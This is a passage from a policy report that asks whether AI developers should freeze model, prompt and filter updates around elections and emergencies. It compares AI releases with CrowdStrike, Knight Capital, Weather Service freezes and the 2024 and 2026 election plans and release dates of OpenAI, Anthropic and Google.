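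At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a rule that did require a particular value in the last field. An automatic checker approved it because the checker also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing last value, it read past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The effects were out of proportion to that share because many of the devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres were disrupted, according to PYMNTS's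 *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. It took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon back online.

Customers who had deliberately stayed a version or two behind as a precaution still received the faulty rule if their version dated from February or later. Users who stayed on Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 were in a similar position when its answers changed. A freeze on new versions of Falcon that exempted "configuration" would have let the rule through, just as a freeze on weights alone would let through a new system prompt.

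CrowdStrike could not sensibly have frozen these updates for long, because they protected customers against new attacks. After the outage, it kept releasing 10 to 12 a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). But it now tests them as it would test code, sends them to a small group first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Customers can also choose when to install them.

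This kind of staged release would probably have confined the July fault to the first group, because the computers crashed almost at once. It works well against faults that become obvious in minutes, such as the one in a 2012 software release at the trading firm Knight Capital. It is less reliable when people like the faulty version, as with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Why scores for code don't carry over to new weights

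A typical code change touches a few files, and Meta can score its risk because those files have a history. One of the strongest warning signs is that an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. Mockus and colleagues point out that their method would have no value if risk were spread evenly over the code and the tasks. New model weights have no such file history to check. Training can alter billions of numbers together, and any answer may depend on any of them, so an update meant to improve a model's coding could also change how it describes a candidate.

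AI developers also have far too few past releases to learn from. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 past changes at Meta, of which about 2,000 had caused severe incidents. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. Even if all the developers pooled data on their releases, they would have only a tiny fraction of Meta's data, and much of it would describe models they no longer run.

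A risk score also depends on a record of which changes did harm. Outages are easy to notice, and Meta investigates each severe incident to find its cause. But a slight slant in political answers triggers no alert, and even Cen and colleagues could not find what caused the shifts they recorded in September 2024.

Mistakes in a model update are also harder to isolate. Meta's engineers can often switch off one faulty change and leave the rest in place. If new weights make a model better at arithmetic but worse at describing voting rules, the developer can't simply remove the second effect. It has to restore the old weights and lose the arithmetic gain as well, or patch the system prompt, which may not be enough.

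The comparison with code works better for the rest of a deployed system. Search tools, routing and filters involve ordinary code and settings, which engineers change often and in small steps. Anthropic's August 2025 change to how it spread its traffic was one such change. A developer with good records could train a model to score the risk of such changes, though the scores might not work as well as Meta's do for code. Settings are the second largest source of severe incidents at Meta, after code, and in 2025 the company said its models for predicting the risk of settings changes were at an earlier stage.

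Changes to system prompts are harder to score. Judged by the number of lines changed, the length limit that Anthropic added to a prompt in April 2026 would have seemed trivial. Line counts are a poor guide even for code. The F1 score of Kurup and colleagues' model fell from 0.846 to 0.565 when the model used only measures of a commit's size, but only to 0.809 when it used only measures of the code's structure and complexity.

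For prompts and weights, a developer could instead put the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers, much as Cen and colleagues did from outside. This would show how much the answers had changed and on which topics, although people would still have to judge whether they had become worse. It would also miss problems that arise only in long conversations or on subjects nobody thought to include. Meta could relax its freezes because it had years of incidents to check its scores against. An AI developer has no comparable record for new weights, so it has much less basis for declaring a particular model safe to release in the week of an election.

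## Change controls around market events and emergencies

An event can give a company a reason to leave its software alone, but it can also force the company to change it. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange launched a trading programme for small investors' orders. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had installed new software over the preceding days so that its customers could take part from the start. That morning, one of its servers began sending out orders that nobody had placed. In about 45 minutes Knight built up unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, on which it lost more than $460 million.

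### One server out of eight

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, so firms had four weeks to prepare. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them out until it has traded the full amount. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order.

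Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The flag now switched on the new function on seven servers, but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. Without a working count, the eighth server kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

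From about 8:01am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on the warning.

After the market opened, the engineers tried a partial rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because orders with the reused flag were still arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is more dangerous if the inputs have changed since the old version last ran. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 worked because the previous model could still do the same job.

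A freeze that began on 31 July would not have prevented the failure. The fault was already in place and stayed hidden until the event produced the first orders of the new kind, so installing the code in stages didn't help either. An earlier deadline might have helped, but only if Knight had used the extra days to check its work. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. An AI model could similarly answer questions about the candidates well in October but have a fault that stays hidden until users ask who won.

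A second failure that year shows the opposite risk, that of a hurried change during the event itself. On 18 May 2012, when Facebook went public on the Nasdaq exchange, a design flaw stalled the opening auction. Nasdaq's managers had a few lines of code removed and went ahead without understanding the cause, the SEC found when it fined the exchange $10 million the following year. More than 30,000 orders were then stuck in the system for over two hours. Nasdaq could have postponed the start of trading until its engineers understood the problem, but election officials can hardly postpone a vote over a faulty chatbot.

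### What the rules require of exchanges and brokers

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. A broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" for complying, but the SEC held that this did not certify that the controls met the rule.

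Exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger private trading venues have stricter duties under the eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014). They must test any change to their trading systems before putting it into use. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they must report to the SEC the material changes they have completed, started or planned. If a system fails, they must notify the SEC immediately, follow up in writing within 24 hours and promptly inform the members affected, unless the impact is trivial. The rule also requires a yearly review by objective, experienced people. But each firm sets its own criteria for which changes are material, and the rule doesn't require a freeze before any event.

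Regulation SCI does not cover ordinary brokers. In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to more kinds of firm, according to the legal blog freewritings.law (2025), but it withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. The SEC would have to issue a new proposal and seek public comment again, as Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*. Also on 12 June, the SEC dropped a plan to make brokers and investment advisers evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics. As of July 2026, it had not amended Regulation SCI since April 2024.

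European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 deal more directly with trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and before any substantial update, and a senior manager must approve the release. The firm must record when it made each material change, who made it, who approved it and what it was. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. An AI developer could record the same four facts in an exception log for every change it allows during a freeze.

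All these rules depend on a firm knowing when its software has changed. A broker that builds a trading tool on an AI model's alias may not know when the developer points that alias to a new version, so it could be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. Even if the broker used a dated snapshot, the developer could still change the filters and routing.

Exchanges have another advantage over AI developers because share trading stops every evening and weekend, so engineers can install and test a change while nobody is trading. ChatGPT has no closing time, so its developer has to make every change while people are using it. Testing while the market is closed can still go wrong. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

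### The year 2000 and the Federal Reserve's silence

The financial industry came closest to a coordinated freeze around 1 January 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Banks therefore had to change their systems by a fixed date and then avoid disturbing them. US banking regulators told them to finish testing their most important systems by 30 June 1999. Any substantial change after that could have introduced a new fault into a tested system.

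The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, limited changes to its own systems in late 1999 and early 2000. The SEC announced in 1998 that it would not bring in new rules requiring major reprogramming between 1 June 1999 and 31 March 2000. This was sensible, because a firm can't keep its software unchanged if a new rule requires it to make changes during the freeze. AI developers could face the same conflict if a law on political content took effect in the last weeks of a campaign.

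Few serious failures followed in January 2000. The freezes may have contributed, but so did years of repairs, and nobody can separate the two.

The Federal Reserve also observes a regular quiet period, but it restricts speech. From the second Saturday before an interest-rate meeting until the end of the day after it, the bank's policymakers and staff do not publicly discuss the economy or monetary policy. For a meeting on a Tuesday and Wednesday, this blackout lasts 13 days. With eight such meetings a year, the blackouts total 104 days, more than a quarter of the year. The policy doesn't stop the Federal Reserve, banks, exchanges or AI developers from changing their software during a blackout.

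The blackout can also prevent officials from responding publicly to news. In June 2022 the government published unexpectedly high inflation figures six days into a blackout. Three days later, while officials still could not comment, a Wall Street Journal report that they might consider a larger rate rise moved the markets sharply. The Federal Reserve made the larger rise that Wednesday. An AI company that copied the blackout would stop its executives from commenting on an election, but its engineers could still switch a billion people to a new model.

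### When many traders ask the same model

Regulators worry that traders who rely on the same AI models will make the same mistakes at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of common models and data could make trading more correlated. The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms used models with the same weaknesses, they might misjudge risks together and then sell together in a crisis.

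The statistics behind this concern are simple. Suppose n traders each misjudge a share's value by a random error with standard deviation σ. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is σ/√n, which for 10,000 traders is 1% of σ. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, it becomes

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is only 0.1, the result for 10,000 traders is about 32% of σ, and adding more traders barely reduces it. The actual correlation among people who consult the same chatbot is unknown.

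Some evidence supports the other side. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, put AI models through a laboratory trading game originally designed for people. The models relied more on their own information than human players did and followed the crowd less. This could reduce panics in which traders copy one another, but it would not help if the information had the same slant for everyone who used the model.

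Neither the Financial Stability Board nor the Bank of England pointed to a case in which an update to an AI model had moved a market. The nearest evidence comes from Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly for companies with recent news. Some investors evidently depend on the chatbot enough to trade less without it. The researchers could test this because OpenAI publishes the times of its outages, but nobody can run the same test on an unannounced update without knowing when it happened.

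News about a model can move markets. On 27 January 2025 the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek. They were trading on what the model implied for Nvidia's sales, and presumably few were acting on the model's advice. Preventing that kind of shock would mean delaying announcements, which is different from freezing deployments.

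A freeze around a rate decision would therefore guard against a risk that is plausible but unmeasured. It would take up only eight days a year, one for each meeting. It could prevent a sudden shift in the answers that many traders received, but it would not correct any mistake the model was already making, and everyone relying on the model would still share that mistake.

### How the National Weather Service declares a freeze

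The US National Weather Service starts its freezes by declaration because emergencies can't be scheduled. Its *Critical Weather Day* (2006) first set out the procedure for a "Critical Weather Day", and its *Critical Weather Days* (2022) added specific thresholds and a lower level called "Enhanced Caution". The purpose is to keep forecasts and warnings available when people need them to stay alive.

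Many officials can request a declaration, from the head of the agency to a lead forecaster at a national centre. They have to give a reason, a period and the area of concern. The final decision belongs to the Senior Duty Meteorologist, who coordinates with the affected offices and sends out the notice. The agency uses these thresholds as a starting point:

| Threat | Enhanced Caution | Critical Weather Day |
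|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | Tropical storm watch or warning | Hurricane, typhoon or storm surge watch or warning |
| Severe thunderstorms | Enhanced or moderate risk | Moderate or high risk, with at least a 45% damaging-wind or 15% tornado threat |
| Excessive rainfall | Moderate risk | High risk |
| Tsunami | Advisory | Watch or warning |
| Wildfire | Critical risk | Extremely critical risk |

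On a Critical Weather Day, staff must halt or postpone new releases, changes to main and backup systems, data-centre maintenance and any test that might disrupt the national centres. Local offices stop their own tests and changes if they are in or near the affected area. The freeze applies to the systems that deliver forecasts and warnings, but forecasters keep issuing them.

Under Enhanced Caution, most changes can proceed, but managers review the planned ones at the start of each day.

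Staff can get an exception on a Critical Weather Day if it "serves the greater good", for example if leaving a system alone would be riskier than changing it. For national systems, the chief operating officer, the director of central operations or someone they designate must approve the exception. The *Critical Weather Day Policy* (2013) of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, included its satellite office's five-page waiver form and risk-rating matrix. A form that long discourages frivolous requests, but engineers with urgent repairs have to fill it in too.

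Each declaration has an expected end, which the duty meteorologist can make earlier or later. In July 2026 the agency declared a Critical Weather Day for floods in Texas and for forecasting support in Dallas and Atlanta, which were hosting the World Cup semi-finals that week. The agency planned for it to last 48 hours and then extended it by 24 hours, according to NOAA's notices.

The agency also used the procedure to protect a repair in April 2024, when it declared a Critical Weather Day while recovering from a data centre failure in Maryland. The freeze began on 17 April and was expected to last 129 hours, but NOAA's *Critical Weather Day has been Declared* (2024) records its extension to 24 April. Stopping other changes let engineers concentrate on the recovery and made any new fault easier to trace.

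### Storm warnings that arrived late

On 11 August 2026, deadly thunderstorms crossed the Midwest and the Ohio Valley. From 6pm to 7:14pm Eastern time, Weather Service offices across the country could send prompt warnings only over the agency's own radio service. Freedman reported for CNN in *A software glitch prevented weather warnings from going out* that some warnings reached phones and television stations at least 20 minutes late. The average tornado warning comes only 13 minutes before the tornado. At 6:06pm, the office in Jackson, Kentucky, resorted to posting on X to urge people in four towns to seek shelter.

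One anonymous person familiar with the matter told Freedman that an upgrade to the forecasters' main computer system had caused the outage. The agency blamed only an "internal software issue". If the source is right, the upgrade was the kind of change that a Critical Weather Day is meant to prevent.

The agency had not declared a Critical Weather Day. *BalancedWx Special*, from the weather newsletter BalancedWx, reported that the duty meteorologist's outlook that morning mentioned possible flash floods but not severe thunderstorms. The Storm Prediction Center had put the Ohio Valley at "enhanced" risk, the third of its five levels, and highlighted possible gusts above 75 miles an hour. Under the 2022 thresholds, that risk level qualifies only for Enhanced Caution, which would have let most upgrades go ahead after a review. BalancedWx quoted a looser wording of the procedure, under which any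 widespread outbreak of severe thunderstorms would justify a Critical Weather Day. It also reported that some staff were unsure whether the agency's written instructions still applied during its reorganisation.

Precise thresholds make decisions more consistent, but they can also give people a reason not to act when a danger falls just below the threshold. The looser wording relies more on the judgement of whoever is on duty, and that morning the people on duty seem to have been looking at other hazards.

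A second nationwide outage lasted more than 90 minutes on Saturday 5 September. Gerard (2026) reports in *NWS suffers another nationwide comms outage during active thunderstorms* that the weather was less dangerous that afternoon. The harm from outages of similar length can therefore vary greatly with the weather, which is the main argument for timing changes around it.

### Grok and the Bondi Beach attack

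Chatbots can spread false information in an emergency without any recent change to their software. On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun away from one of them, and a video of the struggle spread quickly online. When people on X asked Grok about it, the chatbot misidentified al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage in one answer and in another credited his actions to "Edward Crabtree", an IT worker who appears to have been invented. It also mistook footage of the shooting for footage of a cyclone, according to TechCrunch.

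Some corrections came within about a day. Grok revised at least one answer and began to identify al Ahmed correctly, with an explanation that viral posts had given the wrong name. That is fast for a newspaper, but most people watched the video in the first few hours, so the corrections were still slow.

No public evidence suggests that an update caused these errors. The name Crabtree had come from a dubious news site, so at least part of the problem was new information, which a freeze in an emergency would have to let through. Freezing Grok's weights that evening would have left it just as likely to repeat the false name. A quick change was more likely to help than to do harm in this case, because xAI could have told Grok to rely on the police and established news organisations until the facts were clearer. Freezing the prompt and filters as well would have prevented that.

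### Fixed dates and declarations

A calendar freeze suits events such as elections and rate decisions because everyone can prepare for it. Engineers know when they have to finish, and nobody has to judge under pressure whether the situation is serious enough to justify a freeze. A calendar freeze would work badly for weather. The Atlantic hurricane season runs from 1 June to 30 November, so a freeze that covered it would block upgrades for half the year and still not cover a tornado outbreak in April.

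Declared freezes are shorter, but they can still add up. The Weather Service declared at least six Critical Weather Days between 26 June and 8 September 2026, for wildfires, floods and tropical cyclones. Together they covered about 256 hours, or a seventh of that period. One ended at midnight UTC on 2 September, and NOAA gave the start of the next as 13:30 the same day, which left thirteen and a half hours, most of them overnight in the United States, to clear any backlog of changes. If freezes come that often, staff may rush changes through in the gaps or treat exceptions as routine. Freezes also delay the replacement of old systems, whose failures can be dangerous too.

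A chatbot with users worldwide would face a more extreme form of this problem, because there is nearly always a flood, an attack or a bank run somewhere. A developer that froze all changes for each one could rarely release a fix. It would need a high threshold for freezing, or a way to hold back changes only in the affected country, as the Weather Service does with its local offices.

A freeze can also be announced too late. In *Critical Weather Day Has Been Declared* (2026), its notice for the tropical cyclone on the Texas and Louisiana coasts, NOAA told staff to "stop all operational changes" from 03:00 UTC on 1 September, but the notice went out at 03:28. According to a follow-up notice, the agency had originally planned only Enhanced Caution, starting nine hours later. Three other notices that summer went out between four and 41 minutes after their freezes began. Some staff may have heard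 earlier by phone or on the agency's website, but an engineer who relied on these emails could have started a change during a freeze without knowing it.

Stock exchanges avoid this delay with automatic triggers. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below its previous close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and nobody has to decide whether to declare an emergency. This works because a share index is a single number that updates constantly. An AI developer has no equivalent measure for a riot or a bank run, so a person would have to decide. If that person worked for the developer, they might, unlike the duty meteorologist, feel pressure not to hold up a valuable release.

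A freeze declared suddenly can also begin partway through a release. If an attack begins when a developer has moved 40% of its users to a new model, the developer can stop there and leave users on two different versions, finish the release during the emergency, or return everyone to the old model. At Knight, the mixture of seven updated servers and one old one caused the losses, and the attempted rollback increased them. Engineers have time to finish or reverse a release before a calendar freeze starts, but for a declared freeze they have to decide beforehand what to do with an unfinished release.

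## What AI developers did before the 2024 and 2026 elections

AI developers knew the dates of the US elections of 5 November 2024 and 3 November 2026 years in advance, so they could have scheduled a freeze for either. OpenAI published plans for both elections and Anthropic published one for 2026. None of these plans includes a freeze, so they leave the companies free to change their systems up to and during the vote. The plans mainly cover possible misuse of chatbots and where voters should get their information.

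### OpenAI's safeguards in 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI published its plan for that year's elections (OpenAI, 2024). When Americans asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, it would send them to CanIVote.org, the National Association of Secretaries of State's website. DALL·E, its image generator, would refuse to make pictures of real people, including candidates. OpenAI also banned chatbots that pretended to be candidates. It didn't yet know how persuasive its tools could be when they tailored messages to individuals, so it didn't allow customers to build apps for campaigning or lobbying.

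OpenAI kept adding to these measures during the year. In May it began sending Europeans to the European Parliament's voting site. On 31 October, five days before the US vote, it announced that from election day onwards, people who asked ChatGPT for results would see a message suggesting they check news agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, or their local election board. It also promised, "We will adjust our protective measures as needed", which a strict freeze would not have allowed.

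After the election, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had directed people to CanIVote.org in about 1 million answers in the month before the vote, and had included the message about results in about 2 million answers on election day and the day after. It had also refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden. These figures show that the safeguards were working at scale, but not how often people followed the links or how many voting questions ChatGPT answered wrongly without providing a link.

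The referrals also meant that OpenAI didn't have to update ChatGPT when a state changed a deadline, because the state's officials could update their website. A system that sends people elsewhere for facts that change needs fewer late updates than one that provides those facts itself.

In February 2024, twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, on matters such as detecting fake recordings and telling the public about them, but did not commit to stop changing their own products before a vote.

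### Voice Engine, Sora and the last week of the 2024 campaign

OpenAI mentioned elections when explaining its caution about two unreleased products. One was Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second sample. In March 2024, six months after the fake recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia, OpenAI described the tool publicly but gave it only to a small group of partners. It wrote that the risks of imitating voices were "especially top of mind in an election year". It did not promise to release Voice Engine after the election, and a year after the announcement it still hadn't released the tool widely.

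The other was Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions. OpenAI showed it in February 2024. In March, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told the Wall Street Journal that the company would not release anything unless it was confident about the possible effect on elections. Sora went on sale on 9 December 2024, nearly five weeks after the vote. Murati had not tied her condition to election day, so the date doesn't show that the election caused the wait.

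In March 2024, Google began restricting the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, citing "an abundance of caution". Gemini suggested Google Search for election questions, and people could still use it for everything else. Google had to change a system that the public was already using, so a freeze that started earlier would have prevented the restriction.

Companies also launched new products in the last week of the campaign. On 31 October, the same day as its election update, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a new web search feature. The next day Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, opened an election hub. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the hub used data from AP and Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information. On 4 November, the day before the vote, Anthropic released a new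 small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to developers.

Search gives a model recent information, which can make its answers about an election more accurate. But because of when OpenAI launched the feature, many people first used it in the week when a wrong answer about voting was hardest to correct. A freeze would have avoided that risk, but it would also have denied those users the more recent information.

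### Plans for the 2026 midterms

By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all said how they would handle the midterms. All three planned to direct voters to official or nonpartisan information, but they differed in how much of it their own products would present.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show polling places and registration rules from Democracy Works and, from that autumn, AP's live vote counts for the US and Brazil. This was a large change from 2024, when ChatGPT sent people to AP for results. Showing the information inside ChatGPT saves users a click, but it also makes them less likely to see the original source and notice a mistake in ChatGPT's version.

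Anthropic put voting information in a banner outside the chatbot's answers. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 24 April 2026) describes the banner, which appears when someone asks Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. It links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site, so both companies relied on the same nonprofit.

Google's plan, as Bernard describes it, relied on links to official sources and on its search engine's ranking and anti-spam systems. When he tried some election questions in June, ordinary Google searches still gave no AI answer, as in 2024, but Gemini and AI Mode now gave one. In the last week of October, AI Mode failed to name the winner of the 2020 election.

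OpenAI and Google also planned to add an invisible watermark, SynthID, to AI-generated images so that people could check where they came from. Anthropic's models don't generate images. OpenAI had also relaxed its approach to campaigns, letting them use ChatGPT for tasks such as translation and internal briefings, but not to produce campaign messages in bulk.

Other companies promised less. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, no updated plan at Microsoft, and nothing about Meta's own chatbot in Meta's election statement. He also reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March to recommend measures against deceptive election content. Such content was also the main public worry in 2024. An update that goes wrong is a different kind of problem because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

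Anthropic's plan comes closest to addressing that problem. Before each launch, the company tests whether the new model treats political views evenly. A model scores badly if, for example, it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The test can keep Anthropic from releasing a visibly slanted model, but it doesn't affect when the company releases a model that passes. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias. Both companies mark a model down for refusing to discuss certain political topics, so tightening a filter in the last week of a campaign could lower the model's score.

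Another Anthropic test used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. But in longer simulated conversations with people running an influence campaign, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such a campaign from start to finish without human help. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

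### Fresh facts from a fixed model

A developer can freeze a model and still let its answers include new facts. A model's weights change only when the developer trains it. Without outside information, the model can't report events after its *knowledge cutoff*, roughly the date when its training data ends. If someone asks about a later event, the system can query a search engine and place text from the results alongside the question. The model then uses that text to write an answer, with its weights unchanged. If a county moves a polling place on Monday, Claude can give the new address on Tuesday without Anthropic changing anything.

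This works only if the system searches the web. Anthropic tested this with more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions, on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and key races. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95%.

Anthropic concluded that users asking about the midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". That is a little generous, because Opus answered about one question in twelve without searching. Relying on old training data is harmless if someone asks how long a senator's term is, but not if they ask who is on the ballot. The test also measured only whether a search took place, not whether the model chose a reliable page and read it correctly.

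Anthropic published these results in April, more than six months before the vote. By late September it had released Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so many people were using models that the published test didn't cover. The newer models may well have searched more often, but the April figures can't show this. If a developer tested its system in early October and then froze it, the results would describe the system that voters used in November. A freeze would have this benefit even if the updates it blocked weren't bad.

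### Changes two weeks before the vote

OpenAI updated its election plan on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms. The voting information from Democracy Works was now live in ChatGPT across the US, in several languages, and AP's vote counts would appear there after the polls closed. If someone asked for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT would produce a cartoon-like picture instead of a realistic one. This was meant to reduce the risk that people would mistake an invented scene for evidence.

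A blanket freeze already in force would have barred these late changes, which were meant to protect voters. Someone who asked for a realistic picture of a worker stuffing a ballot box might then have received one, unless another safeguard stopped it. Voters would also have gone without the new information on polling places, or received it too late to use.

A freeze would have disrupted some of these changes more than others. OpenAI had announced the voting information and vote counts months earlier, so if it had known a freeze was coming, it could have aimed to finish both before the freeze began. The original plan didn't mention the image rule. A freeze is more likely to block safeguards like this, which a company adds after its main planning is over.

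Changes meant to protect an election can still go wrong. In 2020, the software for Facebook's new ad rule blocked ads the company had already approved. The image rule carries a modest risk, since a mistake would give a teacher or cartoonist the wrong style of picture. A fault in the vote counts could be more serious, because if ChatGPT mixed up two candidates' totals on election night, millions of people could see a false result while officials were still counting.

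The vote counts also have to appear during the most sensitive hours, so any sensible freeze would have to allow for them. OpenAI could install and test the feature beforehand and set it to switch on when the polls closed. Brazil's runoff on 25 October gave OpenAI a chance to watch the feature on a real election night before the American election.

In the same update, OpenAI offered state election authorities and makers of voting systems free access to its models for finding security weaknesses. A freeze could still allow this kind of help, because the help doesn't change what ChatGPT tells the public.

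### Releases around election day in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released models throughout the autumn. The table below covers their main general-purpose, image, video and cybersecurity models from 1 October to 20 November. Most of the dates come from the developers' own pages: Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian version of its release notes. The GPT-6.2 date comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and the GPT-6 date comes from Levytam. For the two Claude models, the table gives the day they appeared on Google's cloud service, which may differ from the day Anthropic launched them.

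| Date (2026) | Days from the vote | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 28 before | Google: Nano Banana 2.1 (images) | Developers |
| 7 October | 27 before | OpenAI: GPT-6 in ChatGPT | Paying users, then everyone else from the next day |
| 7 October | 27 before | Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5 | Google's cloud customers |
| 13 October | 21 before | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Developers |
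| 26 October | 8 before | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra | Paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex; developers |
| **3 November** | | **Election day** | |
| 4 November | 1 after | OpenAI: GPT-Image-2.6 (images) | Developers |
| 5 November | 2 after | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Security specialists |
| 5 November | 2 after | Google: Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (video) | Developers |
| 9 November | 6 after | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying users; developers |
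| 10 November | 7 after | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | Developers |
| 12 November | 9 after | Google: Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Developers; Google Search users worldwide |
| 17 November | 14 after | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex; developers |
| 18 November | 15 after | Google: Gemini 4 Neon | Developers |

Google Cloud lists 10 November as the general release date for Gemini 4 Carbon, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published results for it in October. At least some people outside Google had therefore used the model, or seen its answers, before the election.

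No model in the table came out between 27 October and 3 November, and OpenAI released new image models the day after the vote. Someone looking for an unannounced freeze might find this suspicious, but the gap between 13 and 26 October was longer, and chance could explain both. The releases fell on 11 of the period's 37 working days, which left 26 without one. If those 11 dates had been random, the probability that all six working days from 27 October to election day would have no release is

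C(26, 6) / C(37, 6) ≈ 0.10,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from n. A one-in-ten coincidence is weak evidence of anything, especially since the figure would change with a slightly different list of models.

Google was also still changing its cloud products. On 30 October, its tool that lets models operate a computer became generally available, and on 2 November, the day before the vote, Google gave customers a new way to run Gemini models they had further trained themselves. These changes probably reached very few voters, but they show that Google did not freeze all deployments. The dates for OpenAI and Anthropic could reflect a freeze on new models in the last week, a coincidence, or a decision unrelated to the election.

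It also matters whether a release gives users an extra option or replaces what they already have. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 to subscribers for their hardest technical work but still recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks, so people could ignore the new model and carry on as before. In October, by contrast, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-6.

GPT-6.1 Terra came out eight days before the vote. People could choose it from a list, but OpenAI noted that some paying users might also find it in place of GPT-6.1 Sol in the default settings of ChatGPT Work, so they could get a different model without asking for one. The risk to the election was probably small, since ChatGPT Work is mainly for tasks such as filling in forms and drafting proposals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as "a significant step up on factuality", and a two-week freeze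 would have delayed that improvement until after the vote.

Google made a less visible replacement on 8 October. It retired two older models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and automatically redirected their requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash respectively, according to its Gemini API changelog (Google, 2026). An outside company could have tested a voting-information app on version 3.7 and, without changing its own code, had the app switched to a different model less than four weeks before the election. Developers could learn of the change from Google's notice, but voters using the app would have had no reason to look there.

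Retiring a model could therefore defeat a freeze as easily as launching one. If a developer released nothing new before a vote but kept retiring old models on schedule, some users would still be moved to a different model.

### Delays for safety reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn of 2026, citing safety or security. These delays show that the companies can stop a valuable release when they want to, but the delays worked differently from an election freeze.

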